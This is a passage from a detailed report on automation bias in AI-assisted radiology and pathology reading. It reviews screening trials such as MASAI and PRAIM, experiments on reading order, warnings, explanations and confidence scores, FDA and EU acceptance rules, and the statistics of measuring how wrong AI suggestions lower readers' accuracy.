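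CAD may have failed to help for other reasons. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on an optimistic estimate, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer, and might dismiss the correct mark too. Pillar, writing for HealthManagement.org, quotes Fenton's suggestion that digital mammography had improved so much that it hid any small benefit from CAD. However, AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 American study in which Gromet and colleagues found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls.

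### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, provides the strongest evidence about a current AI system in screening. Researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, which the American studies could not ensure.

The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists (Lund University, *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*).

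Sánchez notes that in an interim analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 for the whole trial, a statistically significant increase of 29%, with 44% less reading work.

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that screening misses fewer dangerous cancers, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore reports the number of interval cancers as the main outcome.

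| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. It appeared across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancer, but not for cancer still confined to the milk ducts or lobules where it began.

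The trial's researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly met this criterion. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% reduction as established, but the interval is also consistent with no reduction or a modest increase.

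MASAI tested a whole way of organising screening. When the AI gave a cancer a score below 10, only one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two, and the score or the lack of a mark might also have reassured that radiologist. Any harm from either would have tended to increase the number of interval cancers, and there was no measurable increase. But the trial can't separate the two effects, because its comparison group had two readers without AI rather than one. The older trial in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) has a similar limitation, because it compared one reader using CAD with two readers.

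### The PRAIM study in Germany

PRAIM was larger than MASAI but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use the AI. An examination was placed in the AI group if at least one of them had submitted a report through the AI software. In more than half of these examinations, the other radiologist had not used it.

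The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists first read the most suspicious examinations without AI marks. If they judged one unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert showed where the AI had found something and prompted them to reconsider. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor an alert.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

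The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists preferred to read normal-tagged examinations with the AI software and then switch to their usual software for the others, so the control group had a higher share of cancers. They did this partly because the AI software lacked some useful features, such as zooming in on all four images at once. The researchers corrected for this imbalance by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with either software. They also tested their method on a "placebo" with no real AI effect and, as expected, found almost no difference. This makes a large remaining bias less likely, but it doesn't replace randomisation.

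The safety net seems to account for much of the gain. It showed an alert in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

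### General radiologists in July 2026

Specialists did much of the reading in the European programmes, but general radiologists read many American women's mammograms. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast imaging specialists, published in *Radiology* on July 21. The study's lead author, Matthew McCabe, works for DeepHealth, which makes the AI system.

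With AI, general radiologists' cancer detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 examinations, similar to the specialists' 4.76 with AI. The specialists' rate did not change significantly. The general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, and a larger share of the patients they recalled had cancer.

Besides helping the first reader, the AI could trigger a Safeguard Review, in which a breast imaging expert looked again at an examination that the AI had flagged as suspicious when the radiologist had decided not to recall the woman. Some of the additional cancers may therefore have been found because of a second human opinion. The researchers also acknowledge that knowing about this review may have changed how often radiologists recalled women.

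*Multistage AI driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, an earlier abstract that appears to describe the same study, compares examinations from September 2021 to May 2022 with those from August to December 2022. Radiologists in the first period used older CAD tools, so the baseline was not unaided reading. Other changes during 2022 could also have affected the results, although a general change in the patients would probably have raised the specialists' detection rate too.

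The Safeguard Review can catch a cancer that the radiologist misses only if the AI flags it. Automation bias would make it more common for both to miss a cancer. The study had no data on interval cancers or false negatives, so it can't show whether such errors increased.

### What readers did with cancers that the AI missed

None of these studies compares assisted and unaided reading of the same cancers that the AI missed. PRAIM comes closest, because the AI assessed every examination, whether or not the radiologists used its software. The table covers only the examinations that the AI tagged as normal, and the rates are not adjusted for differences between radiologists.

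| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 examinations | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 of these cancers, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. One would expect this difference if a "normal" tag made radiologists less likely to notice a cancer, and it is similar in size to the loss in the British eye-tracking experiment.

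The evidence is weak, though. With so few cancers, the difference is on the border of statistical significance. Radiologists also chose which software to use. If they noticed something odd in an examination tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for a better look, the cancer could be counted in the control group. They could also see the tag in the worklist before choosing, so it may have influenced some control readings.

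The recall figures don't fit a simple account of automation bias either. Radiologists sent these women to a consensus conference and recalled them slightly more often, whereas reassurance from the tag should have made both less common. The tag might still have affected how carefully radiologists searched for subtle cancers. Median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert, but normal examinations may be quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

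Other studies count only the cancers that readers found, or only those they missed. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes a double-reading programme in which radiologists using AI found 108 cancers. The AI had rated only one of these as low risk and 32 as intermediate, so the radiologists sometimes found cancer despite a reassuring score. However, this count excludes any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

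*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* has the opposite limitation. It examined 18 interval cancers in patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers, all of which readers had missed. The AI had marked the right place in only three. Because readers missed all 18, the study can't show how often they catch the AI's errors. It also can't show whether they would have found any of these cancers without AI, since some may have been invisible on the mammogram. MRI scans of women at high risk found nine of the 18.

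### Do good programme results refute the laboratory findings?

The experiment by Taib and colleagues measured sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed, while the July 2026 study of general radiologists measured detection across all examinations, so both results could be true of the same radiologists. Pesapane describes the results as pointing in opposite directions and argues that the human reader explains the difference, but the studies' different measures are a simpler explanation.

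In PRAIM, radiologists could have missed every cancer that the AI wrongly tagged as normal with little effect on the overall detection rate. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study in which radiologists did not read the two-thirds of examinations that the AI classified as low risk. The cancer detection rate still rose by 15%, as did the recall rate. Radiologists could not correct the AI's errors on the unread examinations, but the overall result was favourable.

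These results do not mean that the losses seen in the laboratory occur in practice, and good programme results can put some limit on how large the losses are. MASAI allows a rough calculation. In a separate group of women, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. If the same percentages applied in MASAI's control group, about 76 of every 100 cancers would have had the highest score and 24 a lower one. The table shows three ways AI-supported screening could have reached the sensitivity seen in the trial.

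| | Found among 76 cancers with the highest score | Found among 24 other cancers | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| With AI, no loss | 71 | 10 | 81 |
| With AI, moderate loss | 74 | 7 | 81 |
| With AI, largest possible loss | 76 | 5 | 81 |

The largest possible loss would be five of the 24 lower-scoring cancers, or about 21 percentage points. A loss that large would require radiologists to find every cancer with the highest score, which is unrealistic because some interval cancers are invisible at screening. On these figures, a loss as large as the 32 points in the British experiment seems unlikely in MASAI.

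However, the limit depends on the 7-point improvement in sensitivity, which is uncertain. If the true improvement were only 1 point, radiologists could in principle have missed all ten of the lower-scoring cancers that double reading would have found, and made up for them by finding other cancers. A low score is also not quite the same as an AI false negative, since the AI can give an examination a high score but mark the wrong area.

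How a screening programme uses AI also affects what it can show about cancers missed because of the AI. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, two radiologists first read each examination as usual, and the AI then flagged some for another review. This produced 24 more cancer diagnoses and 70 more recalls. The AI could only add to the cancers already found, so its misses could do harm only if radiologists became less careful because they knew it would check their work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study could not see the AI's results, so the study provides little evidence about how wrong suggestions influence a reader.

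A screening programme could directly measure how many cancers radiologists miss because of wrong AI suggestions if they recorded a decision before and after seeing the AI's output, and researchers then followed the women long enough to identify the missed cancers. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists' accuracy with and without AI in a Korean programme with one reader per examination. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and the recall rate did not change significantly. These preliminary figures show only the net difference, so radiologists could still have found some cancers only without AI. The final results, which will include data from the national cancer register, are due after 2026, according to Springer Nature Communities' *The AI-STREAM Study*.

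## Experiments on display, reading order and warnings

The same wrong suggestion on the same image can do different amounts of harm depending on how a product presents it. A product may show its suggestion immediately or wait for the reader's own answer, and it may add a heatmap, a confidence score or a warning. If presentation matters much, the loss of accuracy measured with one interface is a poor guide to the loss with another. Few experiments have varied these details, and some of those used X-rays of dogs or participants with no medical training.

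### Answering before the AI does

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two reading orders among 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. A real AI system gave a likelihood for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output as soon as the X-ray opened. The other eight recorded all their answers before revealing the output, and could then revise their answers.

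Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who first answered without it. The table shows accuracy for the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least, where the reference diagnosis is most reliable.

| When the AI output appeared | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
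|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 96% | 62% |
| After a first answer | 94% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output were therefore about 4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about 2 points less accurate when it was right. With those differences, the two orders would give equal accuracy if the AI were wrong a third of the time. It was wrong on about 6% of all findings, so showing the output immediately was slightly better overall (91% against 90%). All these differences are small compared with their uncertainty. The lower accuracy when the AI was right came from extra false alarms. When the AI had correctly flagged a finding, radiologists who answered first missed it slightly less often (8% against 11%).

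Answering first seems to have protected radiologists mainly because they then ignored the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with it. They rated its advice as useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the group that saw the advice immediately. Their accuracy is therefore close to what they would have achieved without AI, which the experiment did not measure directly. Using their accuracy as the baseline, showing wrong output immediately lowered accuracy by roughly 4 points, though the two groups were different people.

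The extra step did not measurably slow reading. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so 19 people were too few to detect a modest difference. But the radiologists who answered first felt that the AI did less to speed them up.

The order mattered least for the most serious findings. The two groups' reporting rates were 67% and 65% for flagged findings that needed immediate care, and 76% and 65% for other flagged findings. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results, but it suggests that people check the AI more carefully when an error could be dangerous.

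In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, by contrast, a wrong category biased almost as many of the decisions made by breast radiologists in Milan when it appeared after a first reading as when it appeared before one. Those suggestions were only one category off, so accepting one may have felt like a minor correction, whereas the veterinary radiologists would have had to go back through a list of 33 findings they had just completed. A first answer protects readers only if they are reluctant to change it, which probably depends on how plausible the suggestion is and how much work a revision takes.

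### Searching before the marks appear

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested reading order in a search task where cancer was fairly rare. The participants came from the University of Warwick's volunteer pool, were 19 years old on average and had no previous training in reading mammograms. They learned to recognise four cancers, which Kunar had pasted onto normal mammograms.

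In each session, participants judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of them with cancer. Red boxes, presented as CAD output, marked 60 of the cancers correctly. The box was in the wrong place for another 20 cancers, and the last 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box.

Twenty people did the task twice. They missed 29% of cancers when the boxes were visible from the start and 21% when the boxes appeared only after a first answer, with no significant difference in false alarms. Searching first helped when the box was in the wrong place. The difference was not significant when there was no box, so this experiment does not show that searching first prevents the misses that caused most concern in the British mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues.

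However, when the box was correct, participants missed 11% of cancers if they searched first, compared with 6% if they saw the box from the start. Kunar suggests that people who have committed to an answer find it easier to dismiss a mark that contradicts it.

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how many cancers the software fails to mark. In the experiment, it failed to mark 40%, which is high for a current system. The overall figures imply that searching first prevented between 15 and 28 misses per 100 cancers without a correct box, depending on whether the totals weight the three kinds of cancer equally or by number. It also added 5 misses per 100 correctly marked cancers, so the two effects would balance if the software missed between 15% and 26% of cancers. The Japanese system described earlier missed 21%, which is within that range. With a system that missed only 5% or 10%,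 readers would find more cancers if they saw the marks immediately.

The second look took about half a second, on top of 1.3 seconds for the first, so participants evidently did not search the image again. Kunar thinks they took the box as a sign that they had overlooked something and changed their answer to "cancer", even when the box was in the wrong place. They did not have to point to the cancer, so some of these answers may have been correct even though the participants had not found it.

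Kunar also cites a 2019 eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than when no marks would follow. Any such effect was evidently too small to cancel the benefit in Kunar's experiment.

#### Marks on request

In a separate experiment, Kunar let participants choose whether to see the boxes after giving their first answer. Participants chose to see them for only 34% of mammograms, and hardly more often when there was a cancer. False alarms fell from 30% when the boxes were always visible to 17% when they were optional, but missed cancers rose from 26% to 32%.

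Many radiologists say they would like to switch AI output on and off, and this result shows a possible drawback of letting them. But it doesn't reliably show how often they would use the output. Kunar had to discard about 14% of the responses because they came within a fifth of a second, too quickly for anyone to have looked at the mammogram. In the online experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists skipped the optional suggestions in only 16% of tasks.

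Kunar argues that experts and novices search images in basically the same way. That may make the direction of the results relevant to radiologists, but not their size, because the British readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case without marks, about 20 times as long as these participants, and know far more about what cancer can look like.

### Warning people that the aid makes mistakes

A warning takes almost no effort to add, so it would be an attractive safeguard if it worked. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) ran three experiments with similar boxes, each with 40 participants who had no medical training. Half read a message about the aid's benefits and half read one about its dangers.

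In the first experiment, one group read a mild warning that the marks, if used incorrectly, were likely to make them miss a cancer. This group made about as many errors as the group that read that the marks greatly help people find cancer.

In the second experiment, one group received a much stronger warning that the marks were often wrong and should be ignored. The other group was told to use them. Half the mammograms contained cancer. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when a healthy mammogram had a mark. The two groups did not differ significantly when a cancer had no mark.

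The third experiment repeated this with cancer in 10% of the mammograms. The strong warning again reduced false alarms, but it no longer reduced missed cancers. This result is more relevant to screening, where cancer is much rarer still.

| Warning | Share of images with cancer | Missed cancers when the box was in the wrong place | False alarms on marked healthy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25% (another 25% had a benign mass) | No significant effect | No significant effect |
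| Strong | 50% | Fewer | Fewer |
| Strong | 10% | No significant effect | Fewer |

The strong warning did not detectably hurt performance when the box was correct, and it did not slow people down. In the second experiment, the warned group averaged 1.6 seconds per response and the other group 1.7. Even the warned group could not ignore the marks completely, since a correct box still helped them and a wrong one still misled them.

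These results give only limited support for warnings. No group received a neutral message, so the groups may have differed partly because one was encouraged to rely on the marks. Kunar and Watson also had no group without marks, so they could not measure how much of the loss the warning removed. A hospital that wants radiologists to use an AI system could not reasonably tell them to ignore it. The mild warning, which was closer to what a hospital might say, had no measurable effect.

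Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found a similar result with radiologists. Besides testing explanations, they tried to give the radiologists a positive, negative, ambivalent or neutral attitude to AI before the mammogram readings. The radiologists followed both right and wrong suggestions whichever message they had received. Kunar and Watson suggest that trainees might benefit more than experienced radiologists from learning about an aid's mistakes, but they tested neither group.

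### Do explanations help readers reject wrong suggestions?

An explanation might reveal that a suggestion is wrong by showing that the AI relied on something irrelevant, or it might make the wrong suggestion more convincing. Experiments with radiologists have had conflicting results.

In Milan, biased decisions were about half as common with heatmaps. But in the online experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, neither partial nor extensive explanations made much difference to how often radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

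In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions ran a larger experiment comparing two types of explanation. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and three-quarters of all participants were residents. Each looked at eight chest X-rays, then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random for each participant.

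About half the physicians saw a box marking the region of the X-ray that supported the AI's diagnosis, which the researchers call a local explanation. The others instead saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own, which is a global explanation because it shows how the AI works in general.

| Explanation | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Average time spent on right advice | Average time spent on wrong advice |
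|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19.0 seconds | 19.6 seconds |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% | 22.7 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes made correct advice more useful and saved about 4 seconds per case. Much of the gain came from two X-rays, one showing a rib fracture and the other a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest). Without those two, the gain with correct advice falls from 7.5 points to less than 4. Boxes are probably most useful for abnormalities that are easy to overlook.

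When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 2.5 points lower with boxes, but this difference was not statistically significant and was based on only 429 answers. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong, which suggests that boxes encourage people to accept advice without checking it.

Every reading in this experiment came with AI advice and an explanation, so it can't show whether either type of explanation lowered accuracy below the unaided level. It can be compared with the earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues because it reused their X-rays and advice. When the advice was wrong, the radiologists in the earlier experiment were right about half the time, roughly twice as often as the physicians in the later one. One possible reason is that the later interface filled in the AI's diagnosis in advance and let physicians accept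 it unchanged. The participants and the scoring may also have differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a gap of that size is a reason not to assume that a result from one interface will hold for another.

#### Why the Milan result was different

The most likely reason is that the Milan study altered the categories but not the heatmaps, so the two did not match. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists created explanations to fit the advice, even when the advice was wrong. A box around a supposed pneumonia supports the wrong diagnosis rather than casting doubt on it.

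*Fool Me Once?* (2024) is a study of visual and written explanations in clinical decision support. Explanations were useful when correct advice came with a sound explanation and wrong advice came with a visibly poor one. Convincing explanations of wrong advice misled people.

Experiments come closest to practice when they show readers the heatmaps that a real AI system produced for its own errors. The radiography study by Rainey and colleagues included such a test and found no sign that the heatmaps protected participants from being misled, although the participants were not radiologists.

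Practice may explain the rest, because the heatmap session in Milan always came last. An experiment could separate these explanations by altering the heatmaps to match the false categories and varying the order of the sessions. Until someone does this, the halved rate is not good evidence that heatmaps would protect readers from an AI's own mistakes.

*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received diagnostic advice from the language model GPT-4, with its errors left in. They were most accurate overall when the advice included step-by-step reasoning, compared with a single diagnosis or a list of five. But the reasoning could still increase the harm from wrong advice, because a detailed argument can make wrong answers more persuasive as well as right ones.

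### Showing how uncertain the AI is

A confidence score could help readers decide when to trust the AI. This works only if the score is lower when the AI is wrong and readers take the score into account. In the French throat biopsy experiment, the score was low for all six carcinomas the AI missed, but some pathologists still accepted the AI's low-confidence suggestions.

The Johns Hopkins experiment also displayed a confidence score between 65% and 94%, but the researchers assigned it at random, so physicians could not have used it to spot errors. The results suggest that the same display can affect specialists and non-specialists differently. When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists more than comparison images did only if the score was low, but helped the other physicians more only if it was high.

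*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that gives readers more explicit guidance. The system, presented in Chicago at the start of December 2026, sorts mammograms into three zones: one where a positive AI result is reliable, one where a negative result is reliable, and one where the AI is uncertain and the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital, who helped develop the system, said that confident but inaccurate AI assessments can lead to automation bias.

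| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with uncertainty zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. Specificity, AUC and the share of positive results that were correct did not differ significantly.

Readers seem to have taken part, since the comparison includes unassisted reading and Bahl called for "larger reader studies". But Hall does not give the number of readers or cases, and the figures suggest a small study. The three sensitivities equal 37, 44 and 57 out of 60, which would fit, for instance, three readers each reading 20 cancers. The negative predictive values also imply that a large share of the cases, perhaps close to half, were cancers. In ordinary screening, almost all negative results are correct even when readers miss many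 cancers, because so few women have the disease.

A rise in sensitivity from 73% to 95% would be impressive if it held up, but it does not show that the zones reduce automation bias. Showing that would require comparing readers' accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong, with the zones, with standard AI and without AI. The most important of these cases would be cancers that the system wrongly placed in the zone for reliable negative results. Radiologists who are told that a negative result is reliable might search those mammograms less carefully than they would after an ordinary AI result. Hall reports no results for such cases and no reading times.

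An AI's uncertainty can also determine who reads a mammogram. HealthDay's *AI Mammography Interpretation Model With Uncertainty Quantifications Can Reduce Radiologist Workload* (2025) describes a Dutch method by Sarah Verboom and colleagues. If the AI is confident, it makes the recall decision; otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram. The researchers applied this rule to more than 40,000 past examinations. It would have reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection rates, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

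Under this rule, no radiologist reads the cases on which the AI is confident, so its errors there can't mislead a radiologist, but nobody can correct them either. The rule is safer than assisted reading only if radiologists would have caught few of those errors, or if having more time for the uncertain cases makes radiologists more accurate on them.

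## Acceptance testing of assisted reading

An acceptance test is a study whose result decides whether an AI product may be sold or put into use. For software that helps people read medical images, American regulators generally want evidence that readers do better with it than without it. But a company can meet the requirements below without measuring how much accuracy readers lose when the software is wrong.

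### What regulators require

The FDA puts most software of this kind in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. Before selling a class II device, a company usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It must also meet "special controls", requirements specific to that type of device.

| Rule | Software covered | Evidence required about readers |
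|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 892.2070 | Marks possible abnormalities on radiology images | The software improves readers' performance |
| 21 CFR 892.2090 | Both detects and characterises abnormalities on radiology images | Assisted readers detect or diagnose better |
| 21 CFR 864.3750 | Helps pathologists assess whole-slide images | A study of the intended users with and without the software |

The text of 892.2070 in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, allows "standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons, or a reader study, as applicable", so a company does not necessarily have to run a reader study. The rule for software that both detects and characterises took effect in June 2025, but the classification had applied since May 2018, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis* (2025).

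The rules for detection software and for pathology both require enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. They define these subgroups by features such as other diseases or the scanning equipment, not by whether the AI was right.

The FDA's final 2022 guidance on reader studies covers detection software but not products that also characterise what they find. For most products, the FDA considers unaided reading the most relevant comparison. It also accepts a direct comparison with an earlier product, but that would not reveal a loss of accuracy that both products cause. The FDA recommends that companies report results by features such as the type, size and location of the abnormality. They don't need enough cases for statistical significance in each subgroup unless they make a specific claim about it.

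The FDA also recommends against enriching a test set with cases chosen by how the software performed on them. This helps keep the estimate of overall benefit unbiased, but most test sets will therefore contain few AI errors.

In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. One is that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not just the model on its own. The principle doesn't set a threshold or describe a particular test.

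Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, and can disregard or override that output. A company could meet this requirement without measuring how often those people catch the AI's errors. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it scheduled the requirement to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date by up to a year.

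#### A proposal to rely on the AI's own accuracy

In October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let experienced manufacturers sell some new products without premarket review. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) covers both types of radiology software in the table above. The existing special controls would still have applied, and companies would have had to monitor their products after sale.

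In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology suggested that studies of reader improvement may become less relevant if only people qualified to read images unaided are allowed to use these products. The FDA could then rely on the accuracy of the software by itself.

The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

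The experiments in earlier sections are evidence against the College's suggestion. The British screening readers who missed more cancers when the AI missed them were all qualified to read mammograms alone. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, an AI that was more accurate than most of the radiologists did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy.

Testing the software alone doesn't show how its errors affect pathologists' diagnoses. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool for Screening Prostate Needle* (Saraf, Teng and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with 11 pathologists who read prostate biopsies without it. The AI recognised all 109 cancers, while the pathologists' majority verdict missed two. But the AI graded only 57 of the 109 correctly, and its wrong grades were more often too high than too low. No pathologist saw its output,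 so the study can't show how many would have accepted the 52 wrong grades.

### A worked example: Paige Prostate

In September 2021, the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, software that checks slides from prostate needle biopsies for cancer. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces the agency's summary of the evidence. The software classifies each slide as suspicious or not and marks the single point most likely to be cancer on each suspicious one. Pathologists are supposed to examine the whole slide and reach a diagnosis before they view the software's result.

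In the company's reader study, 16 pathologists, 14 of them generalists, each read 527 slides from different patients. Of these slides, 171 had cancer, and about half of those had tumours no larger than half a millimetre. The pathologists read each slide without the software and then immediately again with it. They could answer "cancer" or "no cancer", or defer the decision until they had more information, such as another stain or a colleague's opinion. The main analysis counted a deferral as "cancer".

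| | Unaided | Assisted | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 96.8% | +7.3 points (3.9 to 11.4) |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 89.5% | +1.1 points (−0.7 to 3.4) |

With the software, pathologists changed 213 wrong "no cancer" answers to positive ones, but 169 of the new answers were deferrals, not diagnoses of cancer. These totals are calculated from the summary's average number of changed answers per pathologist. The two pathologists with the lowest unaided sensitivity (73% and 75%) accounted for more than a third of the net improvement.

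The FDA expected a substantially smaller benefit in practice than in the study. Patients usually have about a dozen samples taken, often with cancer in several, so a pathologist who misses it on one slide may find it on another. Pathologists can also order extra stains, which they could not do in the study.

#### What the FDA reported about the AI's errors

The summary doesn't separate the pathologists' results by whether the software was right. It reports the software's errors only from a test without pathologists, in which the software failed on 17 of 311 cancers, calling nine not suspicious and marking the wrong place on eight. It also flagged 25 of 417 benign slides.

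These figures put a rough upper limit on the loss. At the same error rates, the software would have called about five of the 171 cancers in the reader study not suspicious. The 16 pathologists would have read those five about 80 times in total. In the whole study, pathologists changed a positive answer to "no cancer" on a cancer slide only 12 times. Even if all 12 changes were among those 80 readings, sensitivity on the five cancers would have fallen by about 15 points.

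The upper limit on the accuracy lost to false alarms is looser. Pathologists changed 96 correct "no cancer" answers on benign slides to positive ones, 83 of which were deferrals. The software would have flagged about 21 of the benign slides, which account for about 340 readings. If all 96 changes were on those slides, specificity on them could have fallen by as much as 28 points. The true loss may be much smaller. The company could have calculated it, because it knew what the software had shown on every slide.

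Even the 15-point limit covers only changes made after the first answer. If a pathologist initially misses a cancer because they are relying on the software, and the software misses it too, the study records no loss. Measuring this loss would require a separate session in which pathologists know they won't see an AI result.

The FDA concluded that the risk of lost accuracy was minimal relative to the benefits. This is reasonable given the study's results, in which pathologists using the software corrected 213 missed cancers and made 12 new misses. But the conclusion applies to pathologists who use the software as instructed, and the study offers little evidence about those who look at the software's mark first.

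### Why an ordinary test can miss the loss

Suppose a company tests a mammography system on 100 cancers, and the AI detects 90% of them. Only ten of the cancers are then AI misses. If one reader working alone finds seven of these ten, their sensitivity is 70%, but the margin of error at 95% confidence is large:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.28, or 28 percentage points

Many studies are even smaller. With an AI this sensitive, the typical study in the review by Zhao and colleagues would include only about eight AI misses.

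Additional readers help only up to a point. Let *C* be the number of cancers the AI misses and *R* the number of readers who each read all of them, both unaided and assisted. If readers are all equally easy to mislead, the variance of the measured loss is:

variation between cancers / *C* + variation between readings / (*R* × *C*)

Adding readers reduces the uncertainty from differences between readers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of cases. Wrong suggestions may do no harm on some cancers and a lot on others, and a small set of cases could by chance contain too many of either kind.

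Suppose that unaided readers find 70% of the cancers the AI missed. With the AI, they still find 70% of half of these cancers but only 30% of the other half, so the average loss is 20 points. The variation between cancers is then 0.2², or 0.04. The variation between readings is 0.7 × 0.3 for the unaided reading plus the same for the assisted reading, or 0.42 in total. The table shows the margin of error for the loss.

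| Cancers missed by the AI | 1 reader | 10 readers | Unlimited readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±42 points | ±18 points | ±12 points |
| 40 | ±21 points | ±9 points | ±6 points |
| 100 | ±13 points | ±6 points | ±4 points |

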